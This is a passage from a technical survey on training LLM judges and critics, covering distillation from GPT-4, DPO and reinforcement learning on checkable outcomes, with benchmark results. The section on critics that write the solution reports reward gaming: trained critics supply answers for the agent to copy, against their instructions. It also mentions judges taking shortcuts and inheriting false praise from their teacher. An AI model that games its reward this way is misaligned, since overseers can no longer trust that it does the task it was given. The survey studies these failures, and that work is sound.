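JudgeLM gives its scores before its reasons, so a developer can stop it once it has given the scores. The usual advice for prompted judges is to put the explanation first, but doing so made almost no difference to the seven-billion-parameter version's agreement with GPT-4 (75.5% against 75.9%).

The judge's size mattered more than the amount of training data. The seven-billion-parameter judge agreed with GPT-4 75.9% of the time when trained on 3,500 examples and 83.7% when trained on 100,000. The 33-billion-parameter judge reached 85.4% with 3,500 examples. At the project's average price, those 3,500 examples would have cost about $140.

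### Four judges and critics from 2023

| System | Teacher | Training examples | Criteria | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM | GPT-3.5 | 300,000 pairs | General qualities such as clarity and conciseness | LLaMA |
| JudgeLM | GPT-4 | 100,000 pairs | One general template, with an optional reference answer | Vicuna |
| Prometheus | GPT-4 | 100,000 single answers | 1,000 different rubrics, with a reference answer | Llama 2 Chat |
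| UltraCM | GPT-4 | 256,000 single answers | Four fixed aspects | Llama 2 |

UltraCM is a critic trained on *UltraFeedback*, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from different models. GPT-4 assessed every answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that UltraCM had an F1 score of 59 on CriticBench, where a critic decides whether answers to reasoning questions are correct. GPT-4 Turbo scored 79.

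None of the four is a sensible choice in late 2026. *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the seven-billion-parameter version of Prometheus 2, a 2024 successor to Prometheus, scored 72.0% on RewardBench, while the paper's own judge of similar size, SFR-Judge-8B, scored 88.7%. General models now do nearly as well. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 86.2% for Qwen3-14B, an open model with no special training as a judge. A new distilled judge therefore has to beat a good small model that a developer can download and prompt.

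### One Prometheus example

Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 write answers to fit a score chosen in advance, whereas most projects ask the teacher to grade existing answers. They wrote 50 rubrics, which GPT-4 expanded to 1,000. For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 questions with reference answers. For each question, it then wrote five more answers, one meant to deserve each score from 1 to 5, with feedback explaining the score. All five scores are equally common, so the student gains nothing by favouring one. The answers to each question are also about equally long, so the student can infer little about the score from length.

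The item below comes from the test set, which the team built in the same way as the training data.

| Part | Content, shortened |
|---|---|
| Question | Explain photosynthesis so that a middle school student could understand it. |
| Rubric | Can a non-expert understand the answer? 1: full of jargon. 3: fairly clear, but still hard in places. 5: completely clear. |
| Reference answer | Plants are like little chefs whose ingredients are sunlight, water and carbon dioxide. Their roots work like straws. |
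| Answer to grade | Photosynthesis is a biochemical reaction. Chlorophyll captures solar energy, and chloroplasts use it to turn H2O and CO2 into C6H12O6 and oxygen. |
| GPT-4's feedback | Decent, but the technical terms and formulas could confuse a student. A simple analogy at the start would have helped. |
| Score | 3 |

In training, the student learns to generate the last two parts from the first four. Prometheus also gave this answer a 3, and its feedback listed several of the same terms as needing explanation, along with "oxygen".

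Kim and colleagues measured the value of each part by training versions of the judge without it. On 80 questions from outside their dataset, the full seven-billion-parameter judge's scores correlated at 0.46 with GPT-4's. The correlation fell to 0.41 without the written feedback, 0.36 without the rubric and 0.35 without the reference answer. A developer who wants such a judge therefore has to supply a good rubric and reference answer for each new question.

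### Getting more from the teacher

Plain fine-tuning uses one reply from one teacher and treats it as correct. Later projects changed this in different ways.

For SFR-Judge, Wang, Xu and colleagues sampled 20 replies to each item from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and used existing labels, most of which came from people, to sort them into good and bad examples for direct preference optimisation (DPO). The full set contained 680,000 pairs of three kinds:

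- **Critique and verdict (70%).** The judge learns to prefer explanations that end in the right verdict.
- **Verdict alone (15%).** In a long critique only a few words state the decision, so these pairs train the decision directly.
- **Reconstruction (15%).** The judge sees an evaluation and has to work out what the original answer said. The real answer is the good example, and a weaker model's guess is the bad one.

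Removing the verdict-only pairs lowered average accuracy on pairwise benchmarks surprisingly far, from 80.9% to 76.3%, whereas removing the reconstruction task lowered it by only 0.6 points. The largest SFR-Judge started from the same model that served as its teacher, so it can't have learned from a stronger model, and much of its improvement must have come from the labels that separated good replies from bad ones. Judges can also be trained on verdicts with known answers without a teacher.

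Lan and colleagues' method, MultiCritique, pools critiques from several teachers. GPT-4 and three weaker models each listed an answer's flaws without seeing each other's lists, because models are easily swayed by other critiques. GPT-4 then checked every reported flaw and merged the ones it judged valid into a single critique. The merged critiques were slightly better training data than GPT-4's alone. However, if GPT-4 wrongly dismissed a flaw that another model had found, that flaw would be left out of the student's training data.

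A further stage of reinforcement learning helped more, raising the quality of the student's critiques from 5.71 to 6.07 on a ten-point scale. To choose training data for this stage, the team had four small models revise each answer using two different critiques, and kept a pair of critiques only if the supposedly better one led to better revisions. Without this check, the same stage lowered quality to 4.84.

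JudgePanel trains one student model to imitate a discussion between several models, writing every participant's part itself. In one example from Qian and colleagues, the question is how long 20 shirts take to dry in the sun if five take four hours, and both answers say 16 hours. One panel member prefers the second answer because it is clearer, while another notices that the shirts dry at the same time, so both answers are wrong. After a discussion, a final judge declares a tie.

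The panel discussed 20,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. Qian and colleagues kept only the roughly 8,500 discussions whose verdict matched the human vote, so more than half of these expensive discussions went unused.

The table compares each method with plain fine-tuning in the same project. RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices subtle differences in content.

| Method | Measure | Plain fine-tuning | New method |
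|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with three kinds of pairs, 8B | Average accuracy, seven pairwise benchmarks | 73.2% | 80.9% |
| Pooled critiques, 7B | Critique quality out of 10, scored by GPT-4 | 5.07 | 5.17 |
| Panel discussions, 14B | Accuracy on RewardBench | 88.1% | 89.5% |
| Panel discussions, 14B | Accuracy on RM-Bench | 77.6% | 83.8% |

Plain fine-tuning means training on GPT-4's critiques alone for the pooled critiques, and on one model's reasoning for the panel. Wang, Xu and colleagues ran most of these benchmarks in both answer orders and reported the better run, so all their accuracies are somewhat inflated, including the DPO result, which looks the most impressive. The panel's advantage on RM-Bench seems to come from the discussion, since a student trained on several independent opinions and a majority vote reached only 78.6%.

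Reinforcement learning then raised JudgePanel's scores to 91.3% on RewardBench and 87.5% on RM-Bench. The panel method itself reached 94.5% on RewardBench, but its models have 260 billion parameters in total and took about twice as long as the 14-billion-parameter student.

### Errors inherited from the teacher

GPT-4's full feedback on photosynthesis praises the answer for using analogies, but it has none. A student trained on this feedback would learn to give such false praise. Checking the score wouldn't catch the mistake, because 3 is a reasonable score. Lan and colleagues warn that flawed critiques pass their faults on to the student in this way. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they never checked whether their teacher's explanations supported its verdicts.

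A student can avoid its teacher's random errors more easily than its systematic ones. If the teacher picks the wrong answer at random in one of every five similar cases, the other four verdicts are still correct, so a student that learns the general pattern can do better than its teacher. But if the teacher always prefers the longer of two equally good answers, every such example supports the bias and the student will learn it.

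This may help explain why JudgeLM sometimes beat GPT-4. On PandaLM's test set, the 33-billion-parameter version agreed with the human verdicts 75% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. JudgeLM also changed its verdict less often when the answers swapped places. Zhu and colleagues had trained it on both orders, a correction that GPT-4 hadn't received. A preference for confident language, for example, has no equally simple fix, because nobody can correct it without knowing which answer is better.

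A student model can also copy its teacher's style without having the teacher's knowledge. Kim and colleagues show a C++ program that should count how often one word appears in a file. Each time the program reads a word from the file, it overwrites the word it is supposed to look for, so it counts every word. GPT-4 found the bug and gave the program 3 out of 5, while Prometheus described the program as correct and well documented and gave it 5.

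### Tests that flatter the student

Many projects, including Prometheus, test the student on examples that the same teacher labelled. On a test set built like its training data, the 13-billion-parameter Prometheus judge's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the intended ones, even for new rubrics. GPT-4 had written the answers to fit those scores, but reached only 0.74 when it graded them. Prometheus had learned how GPT-4 writes an answer that is supposed to deserve a 2 or a 4, so its higher correlation doesn't mean it grades better than GPT-4. On three other sets of questions, the correlation between Prometheus's scores and GPT-4's was about 0.47.

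Kim and colleagues also compared Prometheus's scores with people's and found a correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.88 for GPT-4. This is better evidence, but it covers only 45 items, some from the team's own test set, and includes no maths or code.

JudgeLM's agreement of about 90% with GPT-4 measures how well it matches the model whose verdicts it was trained on. Its 75% agreement with people on PandaLM's test set is a better guide to how well it judges. The JudgeLM paper concludes that the judge surpasses human agreement because people agree with each other 82% of the time on MT-Bench, but that figure and the 90% come from different questions. Researchers who tried such judges on each other's tasks in 2024 also found large drops in performance.

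A broad set of benchmarks can still have this problem. SFR-Judge-8B beat GPT-4o by 4.1 points on average across seven pairwise benchmarks. One of these, PreferenceBench, was designed as an in-domain test for Prometheus 2, and SFR-Judge's training data included examples that GPT-4 wrote for Prometheus. Without that benchmark, the average lead shrinks to 2.2 points.

Measures of critiques can have the same bias. Wang, Xu and colleagues measured how complete a critique is by comparing it with one from GPT-4. Auto-J, a judge trained on GPT-4's judgments, scored 71% on completeness, while human critiques scored 61%. The human critics may have found different faults instead of fewer, and either would lower their score on this test. A developer should therefore check a student against labels from people, or against results that a program can verify.

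### Restrictions on using a provider's outputs

Training a judge on a proprietary model's verdicts may breach the provider's terms. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models. A small judge used only for a company's own tests may not count as competing, but a company that sells the judge or uses it to train a rival assistant takes a greater risk. An open-weight teacher, such as the Llama model behind SFR-Judge, avoids those terms but has its own licence.

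## Training critics on results that can be checked

A small judge that learns from a stronger model's verdicts also learns that model's systematic errors. Developers can avoid this by rewarding a critic when its critique leads the generator to a better answer, or a judge when its verdict matches a known label. This method requires no example critiques and no stronger model, but it works only where a program can check the result.

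### From a result to a training signal

If $v$ is a judge's verdict and $v^*$ the correct one, the judge's reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v = v^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A critic's reward takes longer to compute, because the generator first has to use the critique. The generator reads critique $i$ and tries again $N$ times, and a program checks each attempt:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} s_{i,n}$$

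Here $s_{i,n}$ is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. A critique that points out the even-length case in the buggy median function would probably get 1, and one that asks for more comments would probably get 0.

Most recent projects turn these rewards into training updates with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of outputs for the same input, and each output receives an advantage,

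$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Suppose a judge compares the two median functions four times, and answer 2 is the correct one.

| Reason the judge gives | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 fails on lists of even length | 2 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Answer 1 is shorter | 1 | 0 | −1.73 |
| Answer 1 returns 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 1 | +0.58 |
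| Answer 2 has clearer variable names | 2 | 1 | +0.58 |

The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Training makes every word of the three correct evaluations more probable and every word of the wrong one less probable. To keep each update small, training stops adjusting a word's probability once it has changed by a set fraction, often around 20%. The evaluation that chose answer 2 because of its variable names gets as much credit as the two that found the bug.

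If only one of the four verdicts had been right, it would have received an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. If all four had been right, or all wrong, every advantage would be zero and the judge would learn nothing from the pair. GRPO therefore learns only from questions that the model gets right on some attempts and wrong on others. It uses the group's average reward in place of the second network that PPO, the method behind CriticGPT, usually trains to predict the reward.

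### RL4F and CTRL: critics that improve a frozen generator

*RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023) trained critics on results before GRPO existed. The critic was T5-large, with 770 million parameters, and the generator was GPT-3, which is more than 200 times larger and was left unchanged. The critic first learned from example critiques. For summaries, these were human critiques that Saunders and colleagues had collected. For the simpler task of sorting words alphabetically, a program inserted errors and described them. The researchers then trained the critic with PPO, rewarding it when GPT-3's revised output came closer to a reference answer. In the sorting task, the reward is one minus the share of words that need inserting, removing or replacing, so a list missing one of its four words earns 0.75.

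GPT-3 sorted 63.7% of the lists correctly at its first attempt. Critiques from the critic trained only on examples reduced this to 38.9%, because the program's errors in those examples differed from GPT-3's. Training the critic with reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 66.1%, but GPT-3 reached 65.9% when it was just told to improve its answer, and 75.9% when it was given correct critiques. For summaries, the reward was word overlap (ROUGE), which has the weaknesses described in the first section.

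Unit tests make a better reward. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) used them to train CTRL, a code critic based on the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Coder. They trained it on 18,820 programming problems with tests, using a frozen copy of Qwen2.5-Coder as the generator.

Training began with supervised fine-tuning, since few of an untrained model's critiques lead to a working program. The researchers ran each of the generator's programs and gave the critic a hint based on the result. If the program failed some tests, the hint contained the error message and the failing case. If it failed all of them, the hint was to start again. The critic wrote a critique using the hint, then learned to write the same critique without it.

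The second stage trained the critic with GRPO. The critic wrote several critiques of each program, and the generator revised the program once for each critique. Critiques whose revisions passed every test earned a reward. The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of competition problems, as shares of all the generator's programs.

| Critic | Wrong programs fixed | Right programs broken | Final pass rate |
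|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.88% |
| Untrained | 2.30% | 1.82% | 8.36% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.52% | 3.03% | 8.36% |
| After reinforcement learning | 4.73% | 0.85% | 11.76% |
| Untrained, but shown the test results | 3.88% | 0.00% | 11.76% |

After supervised fine-tuning, the critic fixed more programs but also broke more, so the pass rate didn't improve. The second stage gave no reward for broken programs, and the share of correct programs that the critic broke fell by more than two thirds. Without test results, the finished critic did as well as the untrained model that had them. Five rounds of critique and revision raised the pass rate to 16.24%, although Xie and colleagues had trained the critic only on single rounds.

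CTRL also helped GPT-4o, a stronger generator that it had not been trained with. Five rounds of CTRL's critiques raised GPT-4o's pass rate on CodeContests from 20.6% to 25.5%, while five rounds of GPT-4o's own critiques left it unchanged. On LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent problems, one round of CTRL's critiques raised GPT-4o's pass rate from 32.3% to 33.4%, less than the rise to 35.4% with critiques from Qwen2.5-Coder without critic training.

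### Caddie: advice in the middle of a task

CTRL's critic gives feedback only on finished programs. But an agent that searches for information or deals with a customer may make a mistake early and waste the steps that follow. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) describes Caddie, a method for training critics that advise an agent while it works.

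For each training task, a frozen agent starts work and stops at a random step. The critic reads the work so far and writes 16 critiques. The agent then continues from the same point 16 times, once with each critique, until it finishes or fails. GRPO-style training rewards the critiques that led to success. Nobody labels individual steps, which would be hard because a search that finds nothing may still have been worth trying.

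The critic and the agent were both Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters. Their main task was MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining two to four facts. In one version the agent searches 20 supplied passages, and in another it searches Wikipedia. The agent can ask the finished critic for advice up to three times. The table gives success rates on the version with supplied passages, with standard errors of two to three points. Only the first row uses the agent that the critic trained with.

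| Agent | No critic | Untrained Qwen3-4B as critic | Kimi K3 as critic | Caddie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.6% | 23.3% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.4% | 34.8% | 36.0% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 55.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6% | 34.4% | 30.2% | 51.0% |

The trained critic raised its own agent's success by 25 points and that of three larger agents by 9 to 13 points. Prompting a strong model to act as critic was no substitute for training one, since Kimi K3 did worse with its own advice than with none. With Wikipedia, the larger agents gained much less, 0.8 to 6.2 points.

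Polezhaev and colleagues also tested the critics on other tasks without further training. With the critic trained on Wikipedia searches, Qwen3.8-27B's success rate rose from 50.3% to 58.1% on simulated retail customer service and from 74.4% to 78.1% on airline customer service. There were only 40 retail and 20 airline tasks, so the airline gain is weak evidence. On DeepDive, a set of difficult web searches, the same critic made almost no difference to this agent, and the critic trained on supplied passages lowered its success rate from 48.8% to 44.5%.

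The agents benefited from different advice. On DeepDive, Qwen3-4B tended to stop before it had enough evidence, so suggestions about what to search for next helped it most. Qwen3.8-27B tended to keep searching after it had found the answer and gained most from advice to stop. Timing also mattered in a test on MuSiQue that gave one critique at a fixed step. Qwen3-4B succeeded 17.8% of the time when the critique came at step three and 30.9% when it came at step four.

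A developer who can train the agent may not need a critic. Training Qwen3-4B directly on MuSiQue raised its success to 49.7%, slightly above what the untrained agent reached with Caddie. Adding a new critic trained with this improved agent raised success to 63.6%, but the old critic, trained with the original agent, raised it only to 51.7%. With Wikipedia, the old critic did about as well as the new one. Critics trained this way can lose much of their value when the agent improves, at least on some tasks.

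The procedure also requires returning to the same situation many times. Replaying a few searches is easy, but restarting a software project 16 times from the same point means restoring its files and running programs each time. If the agent has sent an email or placed an order, a developer may be unable to return to the earlier state.

### When the critic writes the solution

On mathematics problems, Caddie's training went wrong. After a few hundred steps, the critic increasingly wrote out solutions for the agent to copy.

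The reward favours critics that solve the problem themselves over critics that give hints. Suppose the agent makes several attempts with each of four critiques. One critique is a complete correct solution, which the agent copies every time, for a reward of 1. Two offer useful hints, after which the agent succeeds half the time, for rewards of 0.5. The last is a complete wrong solution and earns 0. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.35, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training reinforces the correct solution, suppresses the wrong one and does not reinforce the hints. No hint can earn more than a correct solution that the agent always copies, so a critic can maximise its reward by solving the problems itself.

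Such a critic can raise the success rate without learning to criticize. Its usefulness then depends on whether it can solve the problem itself, which is unlikely when the generator is much stronger. A different answer also does little to help a person who wants to know what is wrong with the original.

MuSiQue offers some protection because the critic can't see passages that the agent hasn't found yet, but the protection is incomplete. In one of the paper's examples of successful transfer, the critic gives the agent the exact title to return as its final answer, and in another it names the function to call and the item number to enter. The agent in the first example had already found the title, so the advice was partly a judgement that the evidence was sufficient, but the critic had been instructed not to complete the task.

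CTRL's programming problems are self-contained, like mathematics problems, so its critic had the same incentive to supply solutions. Xie and colleagues found that programs revised using its critiques resembled the originals less than programs revised using the untrained model's critiques. They suggest that the trained critic recommends major changes more often, but supplying solutions would have the same effect. Developers can check for supplied solutions by reading a sample of critiques, or by removing code and final answers from them and measuring how much of the improvement remains.

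### Judges trained on pairs with a known winner

Training a judge requires pairs of answers in which the better one is known. For mathematics, a developer can sample several solutions and pair one that reaches the right result with one that doesn't. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to make such pairs for ordinary requests without human labels.

A model first answers the user's request normally. It then writes a similar request and answers that one as well as it can. If the original request is for a function that returns the median of a list, the altered one might ask for the most common value. The second answer may be correct, clear and well written, but a judge should prefer the first because the second answers the wrong question. Wang and colleagues made such pairs from 20,582 requests that people had sent to a chatbot.

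They then had a model judge each pair 15 times. They kept one evaluation that reached the correct verdict, discarded the pair if none did, and fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the evaluations they kept. Mixtral, another open model, wrote the evaluations for the first round, and the newly trained judge wrote them for each later round. This is supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, but it again uses the known winner to select the evaluations the model learns from.

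After five rounds, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 88.3%, compared with 85.6% for the same model trained on about 10,000 human annotations. Most of the improvement was on safety and on hard chat questions, where accuracy rose from 58.9% to 84.2%. Many of RewardBench's hard chat questions pair a good answer with one written for a similar but different request, so the test resembles the training data. On MT-Bench, the judge's agreement with human voters rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. Training a judge to detect answers that miss the question doesn't necessarily make it better at choosing between two answers that both address it.

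### J1 and DeepSeek-GRM

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO to the same kind of data, using 17,000 pairs made by altering requests and 5,000 pairs of right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems. The judge reasons before giving its verdict, then receives a reward of 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

PPE, one of their test sets, has one part based on checkable answers and another based on people's votes in Chatbot Arena. The table shows accuracy on each part.

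| Judge | RewardBench | PPE, checkable answers | PPE, human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained as a judge | 69.5% | 54.7% | 56.4% |
| J1, 8B | 85.7% | 59.2% | 60.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, untrained as a judge | 85.4% | 65.7% | 65.9% |
| J1, 70B | 93.3% | 72.9% | 66.3% |

The larger judge gained seven points on checkable answers but almost nothing on human votes, even though more than three quarters of its training pairs came from ordinary chatbot requests.

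Whitehouse and colleagues also tried to reduce position bias by rewarding the judge only if it chose the right answer in both orders. For the smaller judge, this raised the share of checkable PPE pairs it judged correctly in both orders from 39.1% to 43.9%. A pointwise judge did better, at 53.8%. It scored each answer separately and was rewarded if the known winner had the higher score, so its training needed no labelled scores. Scoring answers separately also rules out position bias, though the judge gave both answers the same score in 9.4% of pairs.

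DeepSeek-GRM, the generative reward model by Liu and colleagues, learned from existing preference data instead of constructed pairs. Before it criticises the answers, it writes a set of principles for the question. For a request to explain inflation to a child, these might be simple language and a familiar example. In an early test, DeepSeek-GRM's base model, Gemma-2-27B, judged 59.1% of RewardBench's hard chat questions correctly without principles and 64.0% with its own. It reached 68.0% with principles written by GPT-4o and filtered to keep those that led to correct scores. This suggested that a model could gain from learning to write better principles.

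The researchers first trained DeepSeek-GRM on evaluations that had given the right result, leaving out questions that the model always got right. When the model failed, they sometimes told it which answer was best and let it try again. It then sometimes took shortcuts in its critique, especially on reasoning questions, which was one reason to add reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-GRM's reward is +1 or −1, while J1's is 1 or 0, but GRPO subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so both scales give the same advantages.

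J1 used far less training data than DeepSeek-GRM, which took 1.27 million examples for fine-tuning and 237,000 for reinforcement learning. The larger J1 still scored higher on PPE overall, at 69.6% compared with 62.2%, and Whitehouse and colleagues present this as evidence for the quality of their data and method. But Llama-3.3-70B, the larger J1's base model, scored 65.8% before this training, which was already higher than DeepSeek-GRM, a model with 27 billion parameters. The smaller J1 scored 59.8%, lower than DeepSeek-GRM. The comparison therefore reflects the base models more than the value of constructed pairs.

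EvalPlanner is a better comparison, an earlier judge that used the same data and base models but was trained with DPO. J1 scored 5.7 points higher than EvalPlanner on PPE at the smaller size and 1.7 points higher at the larger, but the larger EvalPlanner scored half a point higher on RewardBench.

### What a reward for the verdict leaves out

A judge can reach a wrong verdict by applying a criterion carelessly or by choosing the wrong one. In mathematics the criterion is obvious, and the judge only has to check the work. When the judge compares two stories, its verdict may depend on whether it puts originality above following the instructions. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* that a reward for the verdict gives every word of the evaluation the same credit, so the judge gets no specific guidance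 on which criteria to choose. This kind of training also tends to make a model's outputs less varied, which leaves it with fewer criteria to try.

Their remedy, from September 2026, uses the one- or two-sentence reasons that annotators wrote when choosing between answers for the HelpSteer3 project. The same model serves as both student and teacher. The student receives the question and both answers and writes an evaluation. The teacher also receives the annotator's reason and calculates the probability of every possible next word at each position in the student's text. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The finished judge works without the annotators' reasons.

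Some positions turned out to be more useful than others. For each position $t$, Hong and colleagues calculated

$$\Delta H_t = H_{\text{student}} - H_{\text{teacher}}$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next word. In an evaluation of two stories, the student was about to name originality as a criterion, with a probability of 83%. The annotator had cared about factually verifiable details, so the teacher spread its probability over words such as "correctness" and "fidelity". The teacher was less certain than the student, and $\Delta H_t$ was negative. Elsewhere, a remark that an answer was difficult to read made the teacher almost certain that the next word should be "readability", and $\Delta H_t$ was positive.

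The researchers trained only on the 30% of positions with the lowest $\Delta H_t$ in each evaluation. They suggest that positive cases teach the student to memorise a particular word, while negative cases teach it that several related criteria could apply. The table compares accuracy for judges based on a 30-billion-parameter model.

| Type of question | Reward for the verdict | Annotators' reasons, all positions | Annotators' reasons, selected positions |
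|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (RM-Bench) | 74.1% | 76.7% | 80.5% |
| Factuality (RewardBench 2) | 71.8% | 78.5% | 79.2% |
| Focus (RewardBench 2) | 80.0% | 86.3% | 85.7% |
| Mathematics (RewardBench 2) | 87.4% | 81.4% | 84.2% |
| Average of both benchmarks | 80.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |

Learning from the reasons at every position improved results on subjective questions but worsened them by as much on other questions. Learning only at selected positions improved the overall results, though the reward for the verdict still did best on RewardBench 2's mathematics questions. The selection rule matters, since choosing 30% of positions at random gave an average of only 79.6%, and keeping the positions with the highest $\Delta H_t$ gave 79.2%. These tests are stronger evidence for the rule than for the explanation based on memorising and understanding.

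The method again uses human writing as training data, but only a sentence or two per pair, which annotators can write while they choose. It depends on those sentences naming the criterion that decided the choice, since a reason such as "answer 2 is better overall" would teach the judge very little.

### What matters in training a code verifier

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute because the model has to write long evaluations throughout training. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) tested which parts of this training a developer could leave out. Its judges read two to five programs for the same problem, without running them, and had to pick the only one that passes every test.

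Open models wrote solutions in Python, C++ and Java to 4,903 competition problems, and the researchers labeled the programs by running them. From the results they made 50,000 training lists, in which the wrong programs failed at least half of the tests. They tested the judges on similar lists, on programs written by stronger models, on wrong programs that passed 70 to 90% of the tests, and on programs with changes designed to mislead a judge. The table shows average accuracy for judges of three sizes.

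| Training method | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GRPO with long reasoning | 44.4% | 65.1% | 80.5% |
| GRPO without long reasoning | 35.4% | 50.1% | 54.3% |
| DPO on a fixed set of evaluations | 21.1% | 55.9% | 73.9% |
| Learning only from correct evaluations | 32.3% | 52.7% | 67.2% |

Random guessing would score about 32%, because the test has equal numbers of lists with two, three, four and five programs. Two of the smallest judges therefore learned nothing useful. Before training, the smallest model almost never picked the right program, so a fixed set of its evaluations contained few good examples. It had to generate new evaluations during training and learn from those.

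For the largest judge, long reasoning mattered most. The second row overstates this somewhat, because full GRPO allowed 16,384 tokens per evaluation and the version without long reasoning allowed 4,096. When also limited to 4,096 tokens, the largest reasoning judge scored 62.7%, so more than half of the 26-point gap came from the longer limit. At the two smaller sizes, the reasoning style alone added only one or two points.

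Learning from wrong evaluations as well as correct ones raised scores by 12 to 13 points at every judge size. DPO also learns from both, and for the largest judge it used about a fifth as much compute per training step as full GRPO. The two scored about the same on wrong programs that passed most of their tests, with 67.6% for DPO and 66.8% for GRPO. A developer with a large base model and a limited budget could reasonably start with DPO. Venkatkrishna and colleagues expect their findings to apply outside code because the reward uses nothing specific to programs, but they tested only competition problems.

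### Where the labels come from

These methods remove the need for written critiques, but someone still has to supply the right answer. In CTRL and Aletheia it comes from test cases, and faulty tests produce faulty labels. For CTRL, Xie and colleagues discarded more than 7,000 of 26,443 problems, partly because the tests were malformed. For Aletheia, Venkatkrishna and colleagues kept only problems whose tests accepted at least 90% of the correct human submissions and rejected at least 90% of the incorrect ones. Caddie's rewards on MuSiQue depend on the dataset's reference answers, and DeepSeek-GRM's rewards depend on preferences that others had already collected. CriticGPT's planted bugs also gave the trainers a known fault, but people still had to rank the critiques.

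Constructed pairs come closest to needing no labels, but nobody checks that the answer meant to be worse actually is. If the altered request is too close to the original, both answers may be equally good, and the judge will then lose its reward half the time without having made a mistake. If the requests are very different, the choice is too easy to teach the judge anything.

Tasks without a checkable result remain difficult for both critics and judges. A critic of travel plans could earn its reward from a judge that scores the revised plan, but it would then learn to do whatever raises that judge's scores, a problem that also affects generators trained against judges. Liu and colleagues note that judges of general requests often have no correct answer to compare with and many possible criteria. A developer can easily create a pair of plans with a known winner by making one for the wrong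 city, but when both plans are sensible and for the right city, and one would exhaust a family with small children, someone who understands the family has to choose between them.

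## Whether a trained judge works on new tasks and newer models

Every trained judge is trained on a particular collection of questions, answers and instructions, but developers use it on other material. They may use it to score single answers when it was trained to compare pairs, to evaluate a model released after its training ended, or to match the opinions of a new group of people. Trained judges perform much better under some of these changes than others, and only some of the drops in performance require new annotation to fix.

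### Four judges on each other's tests

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tested four judges on each other's test sets. The judges, JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus, date from 2023 and were built on small open models. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare two answers, Prometheus to score one answer against a rubric, and Auto-J to do both. In the first three tests below, the judge chooses between two answers, and the figures are the shares of verdicts that match the labels. In Prometheus's test, the judge scores an answer, and the figures are correlations with the correct scores.

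| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM, 7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM, 7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J, 13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus, 13B | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.86 |
| Prometheus, scoring each answer separately | 54.2% | 45.3% | 47.8% | – |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 |

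Prometheus did worst when asked to compare two answers directly. When the researchers had it score each answer separately and then compared the scores for it, its accuracy on JudgeLM's test rose from 24.6% to 54.2%. That closed half the gap to GPT-4, which scored 84.2%, so about half of the shortfall came from the unfamiliar format. GPT-4's score is somewhat inflated, because GPT-4 also supplied the labels for that test.

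Changing the set of questions reduced the judges' accuracy much less than changing the format did. On PandaLM's human-labelled test, Auto-J outscored PandaLM and JudgeLM came within a point of it. A developer who keeps the format a judge was trained on can therefore expect much of its accuracy to carry over to new questions. All four judges were trained on single exchanges and did worse on conversations, scoring between 49% and 55% on MT-Bench's two-part questions, compared with 67% for GPT-4.

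The judges did far worse on LLMBar, a benchmark that includes four sets of pairs in which the wrong answer reads better than the right one, for instance because it is more fluent or longer. On these sets, the fine-tuned judges scored between 17% and 47% and GPT-4 between 64% and 77%, compared with 50% for random guessing. A judge that scores 17% can tell the two answers apart but usually chooses the more polished one.

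Huang and colleagues also asked Auto-J and Prometheus to judge only factual accuracy or toxicity, and the results were about the same as with the original instructions, or slightly worse. When they told JudgeLM and PandaLM to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, both kept to their old output format. They conclude that the judges had lost the general ability to follow instructions, but one of their own results is evidence against this. On a safety benchmark, Auto-J scored 86.9% with instructions about safety and 71.8% without them. Adding worked examples to the prompt cut JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 68% to 41%, but GPT-4 also lost 11 points, so that problem isn't confined to fine-tuned judges.

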